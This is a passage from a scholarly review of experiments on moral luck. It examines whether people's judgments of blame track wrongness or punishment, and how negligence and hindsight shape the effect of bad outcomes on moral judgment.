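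The order of the questions, which the researchers assigned at random, provides better evidence. When asked about punishment first, 52% of children said an accident deserved punishment, compared with only 30% of those asked about naughtiness first. Order made little difference to judgments of naughtiness, with 27% calling the character naughty when that question came first and 24% when it came second. This one-way effect appeared from age five but not at age four.

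This shows that children consider how naughty someone was when deciding on punishment, but it does not show that two processes are involved. A single process would give the same result if children had learned that "naughty" is a question about intent, that punishment depends partly on damage, and that they should not punish someone who has not been naughty.

In the first story children heard, condemnation of accidents fell steeply with age (r = −.40), while about 70% of children condemned attempts at every age. The two-process model can explain this difference. When someone causes damage by accident, children need a developed mental-state process to override the judgment that causing damage is wrong. A failed attempt causes no damage, so children have no opposing judgment to override when they condemn it.

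Cushman and colleagues suggest that four-year-olds who have not yet developed the mental-state process still condemn failed attempts because young children react automatically to certain bad acts, such as pushing someone, before they have any general idea that intent matters. The researchers added this third element to their two-process model after seeing the results, and they describe it as tentative. They also had not expected the pattern to reverse in the second story, where condemnation of attempts rose with age (r = .43) and condemnation of accidents hardly changed.

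### Accidents in the brain scanner

If people reach two verdicts, they should experience some conflict when the verdicts disagree. Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment*, looked for signs of this conflict with functional brain imaging, which measures changes in activity across the brain. Participants read stories in which someone either did or did not expect to cause harm, and either did or did not cause it.

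Earlier research had linked the right temporoparietal junction to thinking about other people's beliefs. Young and colleagues found that it was active in all four kinds of story and most active for attempted harm, where people can condemn only the agent's beliefs. Accidental harm increased activity in regions associated with mental conflict, including the anterior cingulate, compared with intentional harm. Attempted harm produced no such increase compared with harmless acts. In a passage reproduced in MindBlog's *Brain imaging that reflects moral responsibility* (2007), the researchers suggest that people excuse an accident by partly overriding an initial judgment against the harm.

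The model predicts this difference. After an accident, the causal process counts against the agent and the mental-state process in the agent's favour. After a failed attempt that hurts no one, only the mental-state process contributes to the judgment.

A single process could also explain the difference. Suppose harm adds to blame but its absence leaves blame unchanged. Then an accident gives people a reason to blame and a reason to excuse, while a failed attempt gives them only a reason to blame. Weighing opposing reasons could be difficult even if people reach only one verdict. Increased activity in these regions suggests that a judgment was difficult, but it doesn't show whether people were choosing between two verdicts or weighing two facts.

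A more specific test would use the poppy-seed story. When Smith dies from hazelnuts, the model predicts conflict in judging Brown, because Brown meant to kill Smith but did not cause the death. None of the four kinds of story in the 2007 study included this combination.

Cushman and colleagues also cite a study in which high-functioning people with autism judged accidental harm more harshly than a comparison group did, but judged attempted harm about the same. In another study they cite, people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, were more lenient than others towards attempted harm but not towards accidents. These results suggest that judging accidents and judging attempts make different demands on people. The model requires a stronger conclusion, because both sets of demands could still be part of reaching a single verdict.

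### Punishing bad luck with money

Outcomes might matter less when people are dealing with a real person instead of a character in a story. Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game*, tested this with pairs of strangers and $10. Player 1 divided the money by choosing one of three dice and rolling it. With the selfish die, Player 1 kept everything on four of the six faces, split the money evenly on one, and gave it all away on the last. The second die usually gave an even split, and the third usually gave everything to Player 2. The choice of die showed which split Player 1 intended, even when the roll produced a different one.

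Player 2 could then add up to $9 to Player 1's earnings or take up to $9 away, at no cost. Before learning which die Player 1 had chosen, Player 2 wrote down a response to each of the nine combinations of die and result. The experimenters carried out only one response in ten, so that Player 2 would not think Player 1 had chosen fairly out of fear of punishment.

None of the 30 people in the role of Player 2 responded to intent alone. Eleven responded only to the result, 14 responded to both intent and result, and five added $9 whatever happened. On average, a selfish result cost Player 1 $4.29 compared with an even split, while choosing the selfish die cost $1.47 compared with choosing the fair one. These players responded mainly to luck even though they could see every combination, whereas people who compare two endings of a story side by side often decide that luck should not matter.

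They also had their own money at stake, and some may simply have wanted to even out the earnings. To measure this, the researchers had another 30 pairs use a die that gave each result with equal probability, so that Player 1 had no choice to make. A selfish result then cost Player 1 $2.17. It cost Player 1 the other $2.12 only when Player 1 had some control over the result. In a third group, where Player 1 decided on the split directly, a selfish decision cost $5.77, almost exactly the sum of the $1.47 for intent, the $2.17 for evening out and the $2.12 for control.

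Cushman and colleagues conclude that people hold someone accountable for a bad result that was partly under that person's control, even if it was unintended. They suggest this habit makes sense among people who meet repeatedly. Punishment may teach a careless person to take more care, and judging by results gives some protection against people who lie about their intentions. Neither reason applied to anonymous strangers playing once, but they may have brought the habit to the game.

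The game is good evidence that the outcome effect on punishment persists when money is involved. It does not favour two processes over one, because the effects of intent and outcome were roughly additive, as they would be if people simply added up points for each. The game also included no question about wrongness, so it could not produce the split between wrongness and punishment judgments.

A later version did compare two kinds of response. In *To Punish or to Leave*, Martin and Cushman (2015) let some players give or take money, while others decided whether to play the next round with the same partner or a new one. The researchers expected punishment to depend on both the die and the roll, but the choice of partner to depend only on the die, because intentions are a better guide to someone's future behaviour than an unlucky result. This reasoning does not require two moral processes either,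 since a person with only one could give outcomes more weight when teaching a partner a lesson than when deciding whom to trust.

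## Whether blame goes with punishment or with wrongness

The two-process model groups blame with punishment and separates both from wrongness and permissibility. In *No luck for moral luck* (2019), Kneer and Machery had people read two new stories and answer questions about all four. Outcomes affected judgments of punishment the most, as Cushman would expect, but they affected judgments of blame and wrongness similarly.

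### The bath and the toymaker

In the first story, Anna is running a bath for her two-year-old son when the phone rings in the next room. She tells him to stand near the tub, believes that he will, and leaves him for five minutes. When she returns, he has drowned. Beth does exactly the same and finds her son standing where she left him. Neither woman means any harm, so if they are at fault, it is for negligence. The story is close to Nagel's example of the baby in the running bath.

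In Study 1a, 196 Americans recruited online read about either Anna or Beth. Each person rated wrongness, blame, permissibility and punishment on seven-point scales, with the questions in random order on separate screens. In Study 1b, another 95 people read about both women, always Anna first, and rated each.

Kneer and Machery repeated both studies with a story about a toymaker. John switches to a foreign paint supplier that has had problems with lead. He believes the problem is over and does not test the paint. It contains lead, and three children who play with his puppets die. Frank makes the same decision, but his paint is lead-free. In Study 4a, 254 people read about one of the two men, and in Study 4b, 320 people read about both.

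The table gives the outcome effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of the ratings). If the standard deviation is two points, a d of .79 means that the bad outcome adds about 1.6 points to the average rating. Dividing by the standard deviation also adjusts for the possibility that people may spread their ratings more widely on the blame scale than on the wrongness scale.

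| Judgment | Bath, one ending seen | Toymaker, one ending seen | Bath, both endings seen | Toymaker, both endings seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | .44 | .36 | .16 | .19 |
| Blame | .39 | .33 | .24 | .30 |
| Permissibility | .26 | .06 | .06 | .12 |
| Punishment | .79 | 1.07 | .47 | .64 |

In all four studies, the outcome's effect on blame was closer to its effect on wrongness than to its effect on punishment. Blame was, if anything, a little less sensitive to the outcome than wrongness was among people who saw a single ending, and a little more sensitive among people who saw both.

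Some of these effect sizes are inconsistent with other figures in the paper. For two groups of equal size, d is roughly 2t divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom. The t of 2.09 reported for blame in Study 1a therefore implies a d of about .30, not .39, and the t of 1.53 for permissibility in Study 4a implies .19, not .06. For Study 4b, the values in the paper's discussion, including .35 for blame and .61 for punishment, differ somewhat from those in its table. None of these corrections would group blame with punishment.

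The evidence that blame and punishment differ is stronger for the toymaker than for the bath. In both bath studies, the 95% confidence intervals for the two judgments overlap, so Kneer and Machery did not claim a firm difference from Study 1a alone. In Study 4a, the interval for blame ends at .63 and the one for punishment starts at .84. Kneer and Machery also group blame with wrongness because their overall averages were alike, while punishment ratings were lower. But average ratings don't show how much the outcome affects each judgment, since people could give everyone low punishment ratings and still care no more about the outcome than they do when assigning blame.

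### Seeing both endings

On every question, most people who read both endings gave the two agents exactly the same rating, though the majority was much smaller for punishment. The first two columns below give the percentages who did so. The third column covers the 89 people in Study 2 who read both bath stories, and gives the percentage who agreed with direct comparisons such as "Anna is just as blameworthy as Beth for leaving her son." The last column comes from a general question that people in Study 4b answered after judging the toymakers. The question was whether two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind should be judged alike if one of them causes a very bad outcome purely by chance.

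| Judgment | Same rating, bath | Same rating, toymaker | Agreed that Anna and Beth were alike | Agreed in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 89% | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Blame | 87% | 83% | 87% | 83% |
| Permissibility | 96% | 90% | 82% | 76% |
| Punishment | 64% | 55% | 52% | 64% |

In the bath study, the outcome effect of .24 for blame came from about one respondent in eight, and everyone else blamed the two mothers equally. But more than a third of respondents gave the mothers different punishments. More people judged the two toymakers differently on blame (17%) than on wrongness (11%), a statistically significant difference. So when people see both endings, blame judgments resemble punishment judgments only slightly more than wrongness judgments do.

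The pattern held in other versions of the experiment. In Study 4c, 140 people read about one toymaker and imagined two endings, so they could not suppose that the endings involved different sorts of men. The outcome again affected judgments of punishment more than the other judgments. In Study 4d, 386 people compared John and Frank directly. Over 80% agreed that the two were alike in wrongness, blame and permissibility, and 62% agreed that they deserved the same punishment. Kneer and Machery also asked another 121 people only the general question, without a story. About three-quarters rejected a role for luck in judgments of wrongness, blame and permissibility, and just over half rejected it for punishment.

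In Study 4b, people who held the general principle that luck should not matter also tended to distinguish less between John and Frank. The correlation was −.54 for punishment and −.28 for blame.

Kneer and Machery conclude that the philosophical puzzle of moral luck hardly arises, because they found few people who believe that luck is irrelevant but still, on reflection, blame the unlucky agent more. They accept that outcomes affect judgment in ordinary life, where people can seldom compare the unlucky version of a case with the lucky one.

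Their questions may have made agreement easier. Every question about the two mothers concerned leaving a child alone, which both of them did. Someone who thinks that Anna is responsible for a death and Beth is not could still call them equally blameworthy *for leaving their sons alone*. Zimmerman's distinction between how much a person is responsible for and how responsible the person is would lead us to expect that answer. The result is good evidence that most people do not think Anna's decision was worse than Beth's, but weaker evidence that they think Anna has nothing more to be blamed for.

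That cannot be the full explanation, because the punishment question also mentioned the act of leaving, and over a third of respondents still assigned Anna more punishment. Kneer and Machery suggest that deserved punishment may depend on other considerations, such as deterrence or the good of society, which give people a reason to consider outcomes even when they don't think one agent is worse than the other.

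### Why blame changed sides

These experiments differ from Cushman's in their questions, stories and design, and any of the three could explain why the results for blame differ. The wording of the questions differs more than the names of the four judgments suggest.

| Judgment | Asked about Jenny, the welder | Asked about Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | "How wrong was Jenny's behavior?" | "How wrong was Anna to leave her son alone…?" |
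| Permissibility | "Jenny's behavior was:" | "To what extent was it permissible for Anna to leave her son alone…?" |
| Blame | "How much blame does Jenny deserve?" | "To what extent was Anna blameworthy for leaving her son alone…?" |
| Punishment | "How much should Jenny be punished?" | "How much punishment does Anna deserve for leaving her son alone…?" |

The stories probably don't explain why the results differ, even though Anna and John are negligent and most of Cushman's agents were not. Cushman found that outcomes affected judgments of blame more than judgments of wrongness both when the agent intended harm and when the agent was innocent. Negligence falls between these cases, so we would expect the same pattern there.

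The drowning may affect judgments of wrongness because the bath story leaves open how dangerous it was to walk away, whereas Cushman told readers outright whether Jenny expected to burn her partner. If the drowning makes the decision look more careless, as Kneer and Machery's mediation analyses suggest, it should make the decision look more wrong as well as more blameworthy. That would bring wrongness closer to blame, but it would not remove any extra weight that blame gives to causing harm. On the two-process model, the drowning should therefore still raise blame more than wrongness, but it did not among people who saw only one ending.

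Negligence may better explain why punishment differed from the other judgments. Many people would call Beth blameworthy, but few would want to punish a mother for a five-minute absence that ended well. By contrast, people readily punish would-be poisoners who fail. If people tend to blame harmless carelessness without punishing it, a bad outcome can raise punishment more than it raises blame. Neither team tested this explanation, and it would account only for the difference between blame and punishment.

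The number of endings each person sees can be ruled out as the cause. Seeing both endings shrinks every outcome effect, but outcome already affected blame and wrongness equally in Studies 1a and 4a, where each person saw only one.

A more serious possibility is that answering all four questions together affected people's answers. Cushman gave each person only one question. Someone who has just rated how wrong Anna was may give a similar rating for blame to be consistent, or may consider the child's death only when judging punishment, where it seems most relevant. The same wish to be consistent might explain why Gaboriaud and colleagues, whose respondents also judged both wrongness and blame, found no significant difference between the two. Kneer and Machery's Study 3 gave each person one question, but it covered only wrongness and punishment. Their Study 1a randomised the order of the questions,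 so comparing people's first answers could show whether blame still matches wrongness when there is no earlier answer to be consistent with, but the paper does not report that comparison.

The wording of the blame question is the most likely explanation of the three. Cushman pointed out to Kneer and Machery that his experiments had used "blame" and theirs "blameworthy", and they add that unpublished findings by several researchers seemed to show that outcomes affect people's judgments more when the word is "blame". The grammar of the questions also fits this explanation. Cushman asked how much blame Jenny *deserves*. Kneer and Machery used that form for punishment, but phrased their blame question like their question about permissibility. In both sets of experiments, the question that asked how much of something the agent deserves was among those that outcomes affected most.

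The effect of the other change, naming the act, is less clear. Cushman's blame question does not specify what Jenny might be blamed for, so respondents could include the burn. The phrase "for leaving her son alone" directs attention to a decision Anna made before anything went wrong. But the outcome still had a large effect on punishment when the question included those words, so naming the act does not by itself stop people from considering the result. It might stop them when they judge blame but not punishment, or it might work only in combination with "blameworthy". These experiments made both changes at once, so they cannot separate the effects.

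### What the words ask people to judge

"Blame" has a causal sense that "blameworthy" lacks, since people can blame the rain for cancelling a picnic without thinking it blameworthy. Cushman answered the causal reading by pointing out that outcomes affected punishment about as much as blame, but this works only if the two judgments respond to outcomes for the same reason. Kneer and Machery's results make that less certain, because punishment stayed sensitive to outcomes when blame did not. If some of Cushman's respondents were reporting who caused the burn, replacing "blame" with "blameworthy" should have reduced the outcome effect, and it seems to have done so.

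Still, the causal sense of "blame" probably explains little of Cushman's result. Cushman asked how much blame Jenny *deserves*, and a mere cause, such as rain, doesn't deserve blame. Respondents also blamed Jenny for trying and failing to burn her partner, though she had caused no harm. Anyone who took the question to be purely about causes would have given her the lowest rating. A causal reading is more plausible in Cushman's third experiment, where the partner touches another piece of hot metal and respondents could easily have read "how much blame" as "who is to blame for the burn?"

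A different explanation is that people use each moral word to judge a different thing. *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021) divides moral judgments into four classes by what they are about and what information people use to make them.

| Class | What people judge | Main information they use |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation ("bad") | Anything, including accidents | Behaviour and outcome |
| Norm judgment ("permissible", "forbidden") | An intentional action, usually one not yet performed | The action |
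| Wrongness judgment | An intentional action already performed | The action and the agent's mental states |
| Blame judgment | A person's intentional action, or unintentional behaviour and its outcome | Outcome, cause, intent, reasons, and whether the person could and should have prevented the harm |

Malle acknowledges that parts of this scheme are speculative, but some of it is based on how people talk. In a random sample of 100 uses of "morally wrong" from a large collection of American English, only one arguably described something unintentional. The phrase "how wrong was what happened" did not occur in the collection, though it is natural to ask how much blame someone deserves for what happened.

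Punishment does not belong to any of the four classes. Malle treats it as a sanction that builds on blame, and notes that psychologists have used the term for anything from a prison sentence to putting chilli powder in someone's drink. A respondent asked how much punishment an agent deserves could imagine a fine, a jail term or public shaming. Some of the difference between blame and punishment judgments may therefore come from what respondents imagine when they read "punishment".

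On this view, Cushman's split follows largely from what the questions mean. Wrongness is about the act, which is the same whether or not Jenny's partner lets go in time. Blame is about the person, including what they did and what came of it, so people are judging the outcome too. Malle adds that people call an act wrong to point out that someone has broken a rule, but they blame each other to influence future behaviour. That includes carelessness, which people often notice only once it has caused harm.

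Malle denies that asking about behaviour in one question and a person in the other is a confound, a second difference that could explain the result by itself, because people normally call behaviour wrong and blame a person. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe how people use "wrong" and "blame", but less satisfactory as support for two mental processes. If the blame question includes the burn and the wrongness question leaves it out, a person with one process who answered both questions correctly would produce the split.

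Cushman's blame question probably stands apart because it includes the result, as "what happened", along with the person. The general distinction between acts and people does not seem to explain the difference. Kupfer and colleagues report that judgments of character, which are entirely about the person, depend heavily on motives and other mental states. These judgments don't require a bad result, and people may disapprove of the character of someone who wanted to kill one person to save others even when they think the act was right.

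This helps explain the answers about Anna. Kneer and Machery asked about blame for an intentional action that was over before the child drowned. In Malle's terms, they used a blame word but gave it the usual object of a wrongness judgment, so it is not surprising that the answers resembled judgments of wrongness.

Malle also warns that people reinterpret questions that do not fit the case. In one study, people with psychopathy rated harmful accidents as more permissible than a comparison group did. But an accident is neither permitted nor forbidden, and Malle suspects that the comparison group answered a question about blame instead. Older adults may have done the same when they called accidents more wrong than younger adults did. It is also awkward to ask whether an act is permissible once it is over, and Malle suggests that Kneer and Machery's respondents may have read "permissible" as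 a question about wrongness. If people reinterpret questions in this way, similar ratings do not prove that the words mean the same to them.

### Changing only the word

*Wording effects in moral judgments* (O’Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2010) tested the effect of single words by changing them while keeping the story and the rest of the sentence the same. The study used 15 stories and 740 participants, who rated their agreement with statements such as "turning the train was wrong" on a nine-point scale. Depending on the participant, the adjective was "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy", and half of the participants saw "morally" in front of it. Each participant saw the same wording throughout.

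The adjective made a small difference. Averaged over all the stories, agreement was 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". The largest differences were in stories about taboo or disgusting behaviour that harmed no one, such as incest between consenting adults. These stories averaged 6.17 for "wrong" and 5.60 for "blameworthy". Both averages are above the middle of the scale, so on average people condemned the acts with either word, but less strongly with "blameworthy". O'Hara and colleagues concluded that researchers can legitimately compare studies that use different moral words.

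Three of the stories concerned moral luck. A drunk driver ignores a stoplight and kills a pedestrian, narrowly misses one, or drives through when nobody is there. The choice of adjective had no detectable effect on these ratings. "Blameworthy" was rated much like "wrong" even though each person used only one of the words, but this is only weak support for Kneer and Machery, because there was little outcome effect for the adjective to change. Every participant read all three endings, which usually shrinks outcome effects. The average ratings for killing a pedestrian and for missing one differed by at most about half a point under any wording, and nearly all were above 7 out of 9.

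Participants also didn't rate how much blame or punishment the driver deserved, and the sentences applied "blameworthy" to acts, not to people. O'Hara and colleagues did find one sign that people can respond differently to this word. In the trolley stories, someone kills one person to save five, either by diverting a train or by pushing a man in front of it. When a diversion came first, people who rated how "blameworthy" the acts were did not clearly distinguish diverting from pushing, whereas people who rated how "morally blameworthy" they were did. The effect was very small, and the "blameworthy" group had fewer than 40 people. The researchers nevertheless advise against treating wrongness and blameworthiness as interchangeable.

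Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It’s not right but it’s permitted*, instead had each of 660 people use every term to judge someone who could commit a smaller wrong to prevent a greater one. Each person read three versions of the same dilemma, in which the act was legal, was illegal and carried a four-year jail sentence, or had no stated legal status. The questions covered wrongness, blame, impermissibility, unacceptability, whether the person should do it, and whether it was the best action.

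People judged an act more harshly when told it was illegal, whichever term the question used. Legal status accounted for 3.1% of the variation in ratings of impermissibility, compared with 1.5% for wrongness and 1.8% for blame. Judging by the square roots of these shares, it shifted ratings of impermissibility about 1.4 times as much as ratings of wrongness and 1.3 times as much as ratings of blame. "Impermissible" seems to be partly a question about rules, as Malle's classification would suggest. The difference between terms is tentative, because the interaction between wording and legal status disappeared when Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal analysed the results by dilemma instead of by participant.

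The dilemmas had no lucky and unlucky endings, so this experiment cannot show whether blame goes with punishment. It does show a weakness in the usual way of testing moral words, which is to compare average ratings. According to Malle, the average ratings for wrongness, blame, impermissibility and unacceptability did not differ, so the averages alone would have suggested that the words were synonyms. The difference appeared when Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal changed a fact about the case and measured how far each answer moved. Neither of these wording studies ran the same test for blame, which would change the ending of a story and compare "how much blame" with "how blameworthy".

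### How a recent review groups the judgments

Reviewers of the field have not adopted Kneer and Machery's grouping of blame with wrongness. Kupfer and colleagues (2026) still group blame with punishment and describe wrongness as depending largely on mental states. They cite Kneer and Machery for finding that a bad outcome makes an agent seem more negligent and also raises punishment directly. But when they discuss wrongness, blame and punishment, they do not mention that blame went with wrongness in the same experiments.

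The omission affects one of their arguments. Some theorists hold that a harmful outcome upsets people, who then look for fault and find more of it in the agent's mind. Kupfer and colleagues object that this cannot easily explain why outcomes influence judgments of blame and punishment but not of wrongness. Yet among people who read only about Anna or only about Beth, the outcome effect on wrongness was .44, slightly larger than the effect on blame. With the toymakers it was .36. An account in which bad outcomes change how people see the agent fits these results reasonably well but has trouble explaining the much larger effect on punishment.

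Kupfer and colleagues also suggest that how people weigh mental states depends on the purpose of the judgment. They say people judge wrongness to work out what someone intended, and punish to deter future harm. They give no separate purpose for blame in their summary. If people blame to discourage carelessness, as Malle proposes, outcomes should matter to blame about as much as they do to punishment. If people blame to assess someone's decision, outcomes should matter about as little as they do to wrongness. The question "How much blame does Jenny deserve?" fits either purpose, while "blameworthy for leaving her son alone" fits the second better.

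For now, the difference between judgments of wrongness and punishment is much better established than whether blame belongs with one or the other. That difference appears in Cushman's experiments and in Kneer and Machery's, with intentional harm and with negligence, and whether people answer one question or four. Blame judgments have resembled punishment judgments under one wording and wrongness judgments under another, so a study that reports an outcome effect on "blame" is hard to interpret without the exact question.

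## How outcomes act through negligence and perceived risk

A difference in ratings between good and bad outcomes does not show how the outcome affected people's judgments. In Kneer and Machery's bath story, people may hold the drowning itself against Anna, which psychologists call a direct effect of the outcome. Or the effect may be indirect, with people treating the drowning as evidence about Anna. The drowning makes an accident seem to have been likely all along, so Anna seems to have overlooked a large risk when she left the room. People then consider her more negligent than a mother who overlooked a small risk, and judge her more harshly for that negligence.

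Psychologists usually attribute the first step to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable once we know it happened. If the indirect route explained the whole outcome effect, people would be judging Anna's state of mind after all, and the two-process model would not need a separate process that starts from harm.

### What Anna knew and what she should have known

Kneer and Machery tested the indirect route in Study 3. The 566 participants each read one ending of the bath story and rated either how wrong the mother was or how much punishment she deserved. They then rated what she knew, believed and should have believed, and estimated the probability of an accident.

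| Average rating | The boy drowns | The boy is unharmed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness (1 to 7) | 6.00 | 5.17 |
| Punishment (1 to 7) | 4.60 | 3.15 |
| She knew there was a high probability of an accident (1 to 7) | 3.38 | 3.14 |
| She believed there was a high probability of an accident (1 to 7) | 2.61 | 2.50 |
| She should have believed there was a high probability of an accident (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 5.18 |
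| Probability of an accident | 59% | 47% |

The ending had no detectable effect on what people thought the mother knew or believed. They judged Anna more negligent than Beth but not more reckless, and their estimates of the risk accounted for the link between the ending and their judgments of negligence.

The study also compares the outcome's effects on wrongness and punishment without influence from earlier answers, because each person answered only one moral question, before any other questions. The drowning raised wrongness ratings by 0.83 points and punishment ratings by 1.45, and the difference between these effects was significant (p = .034).

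Negligence probably cannot explain all of the increase in either wrongness or punishment ratings. Negligence ratings rose by only 0.54 points. Even if moral judgments rose by a full point for each point of negligence, about a third of the effect on wrongness and nearly two-thirds of the effect on punishment would remain unexplained. In the toymaker experiment (Study 4a), Kneer and Machery found no significant effect of the outcome on wrongness or blame after controlling for negligence and probability, but the effect on punishment remained.

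The probability estimates are hard to take literally. People who knew that the boy had stayed where he was still put the chance of an accident at almost one in two. Many may have been using the percentage to express how dangerous the decision felt.

### How mediation analysis works

To separate direct from indirect effects, researchers use mediation analysis, which divides an outcome effect into parts:

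total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

indirect effect = effect of outcome on perceived negligence × effect of perceived negligence on the judgment

They estimate the last term by comparing people who read the same ending but disagree about how negligent the agent was.

Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, applied this to a story about a homeowner, Peter Garmess, who comes home early, hears noises upstairs while his family is away, and fetches a gun or a baseball bat. He sees a shadow move in his daughter's bedroom, attacks at once and kills a man named Drake. Drake turns out to be either a burglar or the daughter's boyfriend, who had come to collect some of her things.

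In their first experiment, 300 people, most of them British, rated Garmess on scales from 0 to 10. They gave him 2.00 points more punishment for killing the boyfriend than for killing the burglar. The reported figures imply that killing the boyfriend raised his perceived negligence by about 2.5 points, and that each point of negligence was associated with about 0.66 points more punishment. Multiplying these gives an indirect effect through negligence of about 1.66 points. The direct effect was only 0.31 points and could have been due to chance.

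This does not prove that people punished Garmess more because they thought him more negligent. The researchers randomly assigned the ending each person read, but they could not assign how negligent each person thought he was, so the link between perceived negligence and punishment is only a correlation. Some people may judge everything harshly and give high ratings for both negligence and punishment, which would make the indirect effect look larger than it is.

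The second link could also be reversed. People may first condemn whoever caused a bad result and then judge that person negligent to justify the condemnation, as in Alicke's culpable control model. This would produce much the same correlations. Kneer and Machery's Study 3 is open to this objection because participants gave their moral judgment before they rated negligence.

A nonsignificant direct effect also isn't necessarily zero. The total effect on blame in the toymaker experiment was modest, and a sample of 254 could easily be too small to detect a remaining part of it.

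### Changing how careless the agent was

A stronger test varies the agent's carelessness as well as the outcome. Nobes and Justin Martin did this with a story that Martin had earlier used with Cushman. Cynthia drives through a large pile of leaves because her younger brother asks her to. The pile hides either sticks or two children, whom the car kills. In Martin and Cushman's 2016 study, 94% of people wanted to punish Cynthia when the children died, with an average sentence of one to three years in prison. When she ran over sticks, 85% wanted no punishment. Martin and Cushman attributed the difference to the causal process in the two-process model.

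*They Should Have Known Better* (Nobes and Martin, 2021) added versions in which Cynthia was negligent, reckless or neither. In the first study, with 343 people, the children's deaths added 5.35 points to punishment on a scale from 0 to 10. Of this, 4.54 points were a direct effect and only 0.64 came through perceived negligence. Blame rose by 0.94 points, almost all through perceived negligence and, to a lesser extent, through how far people thought Cynthia had caused the result.

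A second study, with 341 people, added a question about wrongness and put the moral questions in random order. Judgments of wrongness followed much the same pattern as blame, though the outcome kept a small direct effect on them. For punishment, negligence and harm interacted. When Cynthia was negligent and killed the children, 83% of people sent her to jail. When she killed them without negligence, 18% did, and when she was negligent but harmed no one, nobody did. If negligence and harm each simply added to the punishment, more people should have jailed her when only one was present.

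The versions without negligence changed more than Cynthia's level of care. In those versions, she could not avoid the leaves, because she was trying to prevent a car accident. People may have been lenient because she had a good reason to drive there or no real choice, so the experiment may exaggerate the effect of carelessness alone.

Nobes and Martin also found that readers can infer negligence when a story doesn't mention it. People who read the original version, which left out this information, thought Cynthia nearly as negligent as people who were told she was. Nobes and colleagues suspect that Cushman's readers did the same with Jenny, the welder. In the version where Jenny innocently burned her partner, readers could have thought she should have checked with the teacher or asked her partner to wear gloves.

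Nobes and colleagues sharpened both contrasts in their second experiment on Garmess, with 241 people. The burglar now escaped unharmed, and in an added version Garmess had no weapon and merely called out, which startled Drake into falling down the stairs. The table compares the two experiments. The figures for the first experiment are the points added when Garmess killed the boyfriend instead of the burglar. The figures for the second are the points added for each one-point increase in how severe people thought the outcome was. Because the units differ, only the proportions are comparable.

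| Judgment | Total, first experiment | Through negligence | Direct | Total, second experiment | Through negligence | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | 2.00 | 1.66 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Blame | 1.12 | 1.68 | −0.59 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Wrongness | 1.76 | 1.55 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

In the second experiment, more than half of the effect on punishment was direct. Nobes and colleagues explain the change by noting that somebody died in both endings of the first experiment, so participants had a harm to punish either way. In the second, when the burglar ran off unharmed, participants gave Garmess little or no punishment, almost regardless of how negligent they thought he was. The split between direct and indirect effects is less secure in this experiment because it starts from participants' own ratings of severity rather than the ending they read.

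The negative figure for blame means that, among people who thought Garmess equally negligent, those who read about the boyfriend blamed him slightly less, which none of the main theories predicts.

When Garmess was unarmed, people thought he was hardly negligent, and the boyfriend's death had no detectable effect on any of the three judgments. This is some evidence against the culpable control model, which predicts that people will condemn someone who causes a death even if he was not careless beforehand. But calling out to a man who then falls is also a less direct way of causing his death than shooting him, so carelessness may not fully explain the result.

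### False beliefs without harm

Anna and Beth both believed that their sons would stay by the tub, but only Beth was right. Their cases therefore differ in whether the belief was true as well as in whether a child died. Young, Nichols and Saxe (2010), in *Investigating the Neural and Cognitive Basis of Moral Luck*, argued that people condemn the unlucky parent mainly for having a false belief. To separate the false belief from the harm, they added an "extra lucky" ending. In it, a father called Mitch believes that his son will not climb into the bath, but comes back to find him happily playing in the water.

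They wrote 54 such scenarios and also varied whether the agent had a good reason for the belief, a bad reason or no stated reason. While lying in a brain scanner, nineteen people rated how blameworthy the agents were. When nobody came to harm, people blamed agents with false beliefs more than agents with true ones, and the effect was very large (F = 86.1, p < .001). Among agents with false beliefs, harm added much less blame than the false belief itself had (F = 5.4, p = .03). When the three reason conditions were analyzed separately, the effect of harm was significant only for agents with bad reasons for their beliefs.

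Another 24 people rated whether the agents had good reason for their beliefs. They judged the same belief to be less justified when it turned out false, even when the stated reason for it was good. Harm made only a marginal difference (p = .06).

Kneer and Machery set this account aside for two reasons. First, negligent people often have no belief about the risk because they never think of it. Second, in Kneer and Machery's experiments, the ending did not change what people thought the agent knew or believed. The second objection misses part of the argument. Young and colleagues claim that a bad ending makes the same belief seem less justified, which is close to Kneer and Machery's finding that people thought Anna *should* have believed something else.

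The extra lucky ending also fits the account based on perceived risk. When a two-year-old climbs into the bath alone, it shows that the danger was real, even if he comes to no harm. A near miss can therefore make a parent look careless even though there is no injury for people to trace to its cause. Young and colleagues asked only how "blameworthy" agents were, so their results don't show whether punishment would have depended on the false belief or the harm.

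### Reasonable inference or error

Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, looked more closely at what people infer from a bad result and how to prevent those inferences. In their main story, Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer, houses her workers near a river that flooded two years earlier. She believes it will not flood this year and spends the money for flood protection on new kitchens. In one version, the river stays low. In the other, an unforeseen downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and two children.

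In the first experiment, 169 people each read one ending. They estimated how likely a flood had been "from an objective point of view" and rated whether Ms Russel had good reasons to believe there would be no flood. They then judged her negligence, blame and punishment. The flood affected every rating. Its effect on blame was no longer significant once Kneer and Skoczeń allowed for negligence and her reasons. About two-thirds of its effect on punishment was direct.

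People rated negligence before blame here, so they could not have been justifying a blame rating they had already given, though they may have adjusted their later answers to match their earlier ones. The question about good reasons is also nearly the same as the one Young and colleagues asked about justified beliefs, so the two teams found much the same link between outcome and blame.

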